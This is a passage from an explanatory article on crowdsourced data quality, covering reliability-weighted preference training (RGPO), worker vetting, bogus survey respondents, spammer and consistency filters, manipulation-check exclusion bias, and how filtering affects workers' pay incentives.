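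It then gives each remaining comparison a weight that depends on how far reliable workers agreed. Leaving out workers who called a tie, let *P* be the share of the total reliability that belongs to workers who chose the first answer. The consistency of the comparison is

*s* = 1 + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂(1 − *P*),

which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if reliability is evenly split. The final weight is ½(tanh(*s*/λ) + 1), where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as *s*/λ grows, and λ sets how quickly it rises. During training, RGPO multiplies each comparison's contribution by this weight.

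If a worker with a reliability of 0.9 prefers the first answer and two workers with reliabilities of 0.6 prefer the second, *P* is 0.9/2.1, or 0.43, so *s* is only 0.01. With λ at 1, the weight is 0.51, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous comparison. RGPO's formula never gives a weight below 0.5, so even a completely divided comparison counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one.

The team tested RGPO on the 10,461 preference comparisons that Zhang, Pang and colleagues had used, and on 11,824 from another dataset. They trained two chatbots, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, using DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. The table shows how often each chatbot's answers beat an older GPT-4 model's after training on the first dataset, corrected for answer length.

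| Training method | Llama, ordinary | Llama, with RGPO | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.8% |

Across both datasets and three measures of success, RGPO raised the score in 32 of 36 comparisons, although only 15 of the gains were statistically significant. The other four scores fell by about one point or less. Some of the largest gains came where ordinary training had made the model much worse. On the second dataset, SimPO cut Llama's uncorrected win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, and RGPO brought it back to 25.6%, still below its untrained level. That dataset did not identify the workers, so the team used each judgement's position in the list as a substitute for the worker's identity, and the resulting reliability estimates may not describe real people.

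Most of the benefit seems to come from the choice of labels rather than the weights. For Llama trained with DPO on the first dataset, the full method scored 38.3%. It scored 37.5% without the weights and 35.8% without the reliability estimates, barely above ordinary DPO. The estimates also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, which left about 7,400 comparisons for training instead of 9,200. Dropping doubtful comparisons may therefore explain part of the gain. As a check, the team removed the comparisons that workers had felt least sure about. That raised the score only to 36.1%, so the reliability estimates were probably a better guide to which comparisons to drop.

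None of these experiments included workers who copied a chatbot, and RGPO assumes, like the Dawid-Skene method, that workers make mistakes independently. If the five workers from the earlier example compared AI answers instead of photographs, RGPO would probably rate the three who copied a chatbot as the most reliable and train the new chatbot mainly on the preferences of the one they copied.

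## What filtering recovers and what it distorts

Suppose a survey has 1,000 responses, of which 300 are bad. A filter catches 80% of the bad responses and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones, so the requester removes 240 bad responses and 70 good ones. Of the remaining 690, 60 are bad, so the share of bad responses falls from 30% to 8.7%.

Suppose 100 of the 700 good respondents hold a minority view. If the filter tends to flag unusual answers, 50 of the 70 good responses it removes might be theirs. Their share of good responses would then fall from 14.3% (100 of 700) to 7.9% (50 of 630).

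Whether the filter still brings the survey closer to the truth depends on how the bad respondents answer. If they choose between the two views at random, 25% of the unfiltered responses express the minority view, compared with 11.6% after filtering, which is much closer to the true 14.3%. But if the bad respondents all give the majority answer, filtering lowers the figure from 10% to 7.2%, so the requester would get a more accurate result without it.

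### Choosing workers in advance

The best evidence that filtering works comes from workers whom a company had vetted. CloudResearch assessed about 165,000 MTurk workers using complaints from researchers, its own test surveys and technical data such as workers' locations. It approved roughly 100,000 and blocked 65,000. Hauser and colleagues gave the same survey to about 300 approved workers, 300 blocked workers and an open sample of 300 US workers with at least 100 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate.

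| Measure | Approved | Open sample | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Reading questions right, out of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| Would pay more than $20 for a soda | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |
| Admitted looking up answers when told not to | 3.3% | 14.6% | 26.1% |
| Difference between two trolley problems | 62 points | 43 points | 21 points |

The last row shows how much people's choices differed between two versions of a well-known experiment about sacrificing one person to save five. People are usually more willing to do it by pulling a lever than by pushing someone in front of a trolley. In three other classic experiments, the expected effect appeared among approved workers and in the open sample but was undetectable among blocked workers.

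About 39% of the workers CloudResearch had vetted were on the blocked list. For a sample with that share of blocked workers, the earlier formula for diluted effects gives a difference of 46 points between the trolley problems, close to the 43 points in the open sample.

Five of the paper's six authors were affiliated with CloudResearch, although they registered their plan in advance and published their data. The company had vetted workers partly with tests of attention, so the approved group's success on similar tests partly reflects how its members were chosen. This objection applies less to the trolley result, because a moral dilemma has no right answer for the company to select on. The approved list also did much better than open recruitment in an independent comparison by Douglas and colleagues.

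Vetting may also have changed the make-up of the sample. Hispanic workers made up 10.3% of the approved group and 15.2% of a standard MTurk sample, although Hauser and colleagues saw no large differences overall. Some of the missing workers may have been people abroad posing as Americans, but the comparison cannot distinguish them from honest workers whom CloudResearch had wrongly blocked.

Harder tasks may need a stricter screen. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) looked for people who could judge summaries of articles. They started with 200 US workers who each had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Each worker judged three summaries on six qualities, such as grammar and faithfulness to the article. Only 26 passed an attention check and made no more than one mistake. The team then offered those 26 about an hour of further work,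 and 12 (6% of the original 200) finished it.

This second stage tested only whether people completed the work. It removed 14 workers who had done well on the first test and kept one who submitted most of the tasks faster than a typical person could read the articles.

### Screening before or cleaning up afterwards

Zhang and colleagues then compared their screened workers with 276 unscreened ones on a new task, which was to score how much information two summaries shared. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.534 for the eight screened workers who finished the task and 0.080 for the unscreened workers.

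The team also tried to repair the unscreened workers' data. Dropping people who had worked too fast or completed fewer than three tasks barely changed the score. MACE, the method that estimates how often each worker is trying, raised agreement to 0.380 when the team kept the 19% of workers it rated highest. A stricter cut-off raised agreement to 0.754, but it kept only 8% of the workers and left 12 of the 30 tasks with no answers. Webster's strictest rule for survey comments also discarded most of the data, keeping 14% of the sample.

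Screening in advance was also cheaper. The team put the cost at $27 per worker for the screened group and $175 for the MACE group. The $27 evidently leaves out most of the $514 spent on finding the screened workers. Dividing that $514 among the eight who finished adds about $64 each, but the total of about $91 is still well below $175. The requester can also spread the screening cost over more work by hiring the same people again.

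But workers who agree with one another may all be wrong. On 50 questions, the screened workers' scores correlated at only 0.03 with experts' scores, compared with 0.10 for workers selected using MACE and 0.08 for a group from CloudResearch. The sample was too small to rank the groups or even to show that they did badly, since the 95% confidence interval for the screened workers ran from −0.61 to 0.65. GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.83 with the experts', so the questions were probably not just a matter of taste. The screen reliably found workers who gave similar answers, but the team could not show that those answers were correct.

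### Bad respondents who pass the checks

Attention checks and minimum times are much cheaper than vetting, but they miss most respondents who are dishonest rather than inattentive. For Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, researchers examined 62,639 responses from six sources. They called respondents bogus if they did at least one of four things:

- said they lived outside the country
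- gave several answers that had nothing to do with the question
- took the survey more than once
- approved of everything they were asked about.

By this definition, 7% of respondents from a crowdsourcing site were bogus, compared with an average of 5% on three panels that anyone could join and 1% on two panels recruited by postal address.

The survey included an attention check that told people to choose "Silver" from a list, and 84% of the bogus respondents did so. Even after Pew's researchers added a speed check, which flagged anyone who finished in under three minutes (the median was seven), 76% of the bogus respondents passed both tests. On the crowdsourcing site, the two tests together caught only 7% of them. Bogus respondents there took a median of about twelve minutes, compared with eight for other people. The researchers concluded that many were trying hard to give acceptable answers.

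The attention check also caught people who were not bogus by Pew's definition. The rates of bogus respondents in the six sources average about 4%. If that rate held for the whole study, about 2,500 respondents were bogus, and 400 of them failed the check. But nearly 900 people failed it in all (1.4% of respondents), so more than half of those who failed were not bogus. Many of them may still have been careless, since the definition does not cover random clicking.

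Comparing written answers worked better for finding people who had taken the survey twice. A program flagged pairs of respondents with similar wording on at least three of six open-ended questions, and a researcher then read each pair. This identified 172 duplicate respondents using 150 different IP addresses, so a filter for repeated addresses alone would have missed most of them.

### Honest workers who look like spammers

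People who approve of everything can also escape filters that compare workers' answers, because they often agree with the majority. Testing such filters requires data in which spammers are already labelled, but most projects delete spammers' answers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and could use only two. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale, and the dataset's creators labelled 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was the survey of MTurk workers' opinions by Huang and colleagues, who labelled 40 of the 207 respondents as spammers.

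The team tested MACE and two filters based on agreement. One scored each worker by their average agreement with the other workers. The other, CrowdTruth, penalises workers less for disagreeing on ambiguous items. For each filter, the team removed increasing numbers of the lowest-scoring workers and checked how many of those removed were labelled spammers.

On the MTurk survey, removing nobody would have classified about 81% of people correctly, and no filter did better at any setting. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing an honest worker subtracts one, so at least half of the people removed at every setting were honest. On the harm ratings, MACE and average agreement did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of workers, but CrowdTruth soon did worse.

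The filters worked best when they removed less than 5% of workers, although 15% to 19% were labelled spammers. When they removed more, the average rating of the remaining workers drifted away from the honest workers' average. The filters also tended to make opinions look more uniform, and CrowdTruth had the strongest effect. A requester who correctly guessed that a fifth of her workers were spammers and removed the lowest-scoring fifth would therefore have lost many honest workers with unusual opinions.

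To find out why, Fleisig and colleagues replaced the real spammers with simulated ones. Some answered at random, and all three filters caught them fairly well. Others always gave the most common answer in the dataset, and the two agreement filters missed them. MACE caught all of these in the harm ratings but did badly on the MTurk survey, where most questions had the same most common answer. There, these spammers matched MACE's estimate of the truth on nearly every question.

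Most of the real spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out gave unusually repetitive answers, like the simulated spammers that the agreement filters missed. This is close to the case in the opening example where filtering made the estimate worse.

These results come from only two datasets, and the spammer labels may contain mistakes. The dataset creators also used other evidence, such as attention checks, to label spammers, so filters that used only the ratings were bound to miss some of them. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding such evidence, including completion times and questions with known answers.

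### People who contradict themselves

A requester can also filter workers by whether they agree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which 100 people had rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various prompts. For each person and topic, they calculated

variance of the person's ratings within the topic / variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings.

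A ratio near 0 means the person rated everything on a topic much the same, and a ratio near 1 means the ratings varied as much as if the topic made no difference. The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average than those of the other half. The team then simulated a small labelling project by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the result for 18.6% of prompts.

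The 18.6% figure may be too high. In the paper's appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the team used only consistent raters, and for 11 when it used only inconsistent ones. If the 18.6% combines the two, removing inconsistent raters changed the verdict on only about 11% of prompts.

Some of the inconsistency was clearly error. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. If the filter had removed mainly these contradictions, the flipped verdicts would be corrections.

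But the ratio does not measure such contradictions directly. Suppose five prompts about self-injury range from a question about warning signs to a request for methods. One person rates all five at 90 for harm, while another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If both use the whole scale evenly on other topics, the first has a ratio of 0 and the second a ratio of around 1, so the filter keeps the first and removes the second. Yet the second person judged each prompt separately, while the first may have reacted only to the topic. Removing people like the second would also raise the average harm rating, as happened in the study.

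The ratios also varied more between topics than between people, so they are a weak basis for discarding all of a person's responses. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset, found that judgements of harm depended on both the prompt and the person, and that models adapted to individual raters predicted their ratings better than models based on an assumed consensus. Some of the difference between the two halves could therefore be honest disagreement about what is harmful.

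On this evidence, the flipped verdicts look at least as much like distortion as repair. Training a reward model on each version and testing both would help settle the question, but Ghafouri and colleagues did not do this. They do propose a better test of consistency, in which each worker sees 5% to 8% of the items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. The test would still miss a worker who consistently misunderstands the question.

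### Excluding people from an experiment

Filtering can create a false effect if a researcher removes participants for what they did after the experiment began. Social scientists often use a manipulation check, a question about what participants have just read, and drop those who get it wrong. In *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had done this.

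They prove that the practice can bias a result even when the same share of people fails in every group. Their proof uses a case with three equally common types of people, which might look like this in an experiment with two articles about a new tax:

| Type of reader | Supports the tax | Passes the check after article A | Passes the check after article B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | Yes | No | Yes |
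| Half of the opponents | No | Yes | No |
| The other opponents | No | Yes | Yes |

Neither article changes anyone's mind, so a third of each group supports the tax. A third of each group fails the check, and these are all supporters in group A and all non-supporters in group B. Once the researcher drops them, nobody left in group A supports the tax, but half of those left in group B do. Article B appears to have raised support by 50 percentage points.

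Aronow and colleagues looked for this problem in a repeat of a survey experiment on nuclear weapons, with 2,733 people from MTurk. Participants read an article that gave a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory a 90% chance of success and a conventional strike a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the group. To pass the check, they had to identify whether the article had described nuclear weapons as equally effective, moderately more effective or much more effective. Failure rates were similar in the 90% and 45% groups, at about 6.4% and 7.5%, but women made up 25% of those who failed in the first group and 64% in the second.

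Excluding participants who failed the check also changed the result. With everyone included, support for a nuclear strike was about the same whether a conventional strike had a 70% or a 45% chance of success. Some participants had failed because they considered the gap between 90% and 70% large, when the expected answer was "moderately". They may have read the article carefully and disagreed with the researchers only about the word. Excluding them made the original study's conclusion look weaker than it was.

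The error can also favour the researcher's hypothesis, as Varaine (2022) shows in *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results*. Participants read an invented news story about either economic decline or prosperity and said which one it described. Their answers partly reflected what they already believed about the economy. Dropping those who answered wrongly left more pessimists in the decline group and more optimists in the prosperity group, and the remaining data supported a hypothesis that was probably false.

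Filtering on completion times or comments at the end of a survey can cause the same bias, because the treatment may affect them too. Checking workers before the treatment, or recruiting from a list of workers vetted in advance, avoids this bias because the groups stay comparable, though the result is then limited to people who pass.

### What filtering does to workers' incentives

A requester who pays everyone and then deletes the bad answers gives workers no reason to work more carefully. In the earlier example of a 50-cent task, workers net 20 cents from careful work and 45 cents from careless work after subtracting the value of their effort, and filtering after payment changes neither figure. In the opening example, the requester's 1,000 responses cost $500 before fees, or 71 cents for each good one. Filtering discards some of the good responses, which raises the cost of each remaining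 one to 79 cents.

Rejecting every flagged response would reverse the incentive. Careless workers would be paid only 20% of the time and end up with an average of 5 cents per task, while careful workers would be paid 90% of the time and end up with 15 cents. But 70 careful workers would go unpaid. A careful worker who worked only for requesters who did this would have an approval rate of about 90%, too low to pass the usual 95% filter.

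These losses would be larger for careful workers with minority views. In the opening example, the filter flags half of their good responses, compared with 3% of other good responses. If a worker's opinions were unusual on every task, her pay for careful, honest work would be 5 cents less than the value of her effort. She could leave, or she could read just as carefully, give the answer she expected from the majority and end up with about 18 cents. Later surveys would then contain fewer unusual opinions, and the requester might take the greater agreement as a sign of better data.

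CloudResearch let researchers bar a worker from their later studies while still approving and paying for the work, and the company looked for workers whom several researchers had barred. Workers who knew about this had a reason to be careful, since they could lose future income. But blocked workers kept their MTurk approval rates and could still take tasks from requesters who did not use the company's list of blocked workers. Those requesters probably received more careless work as a result.

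Workers bear some of the cost of advance screening. Zhang and colleagues did not reject anyone's work, but their first test paid $1, or about $2 an hour, and 174 of the 200 people who took it did not qualify for anything further. Careful workers with better-paid tasks available had good reason to skip the test, so the screening may have missed some of the people it was meant to find.
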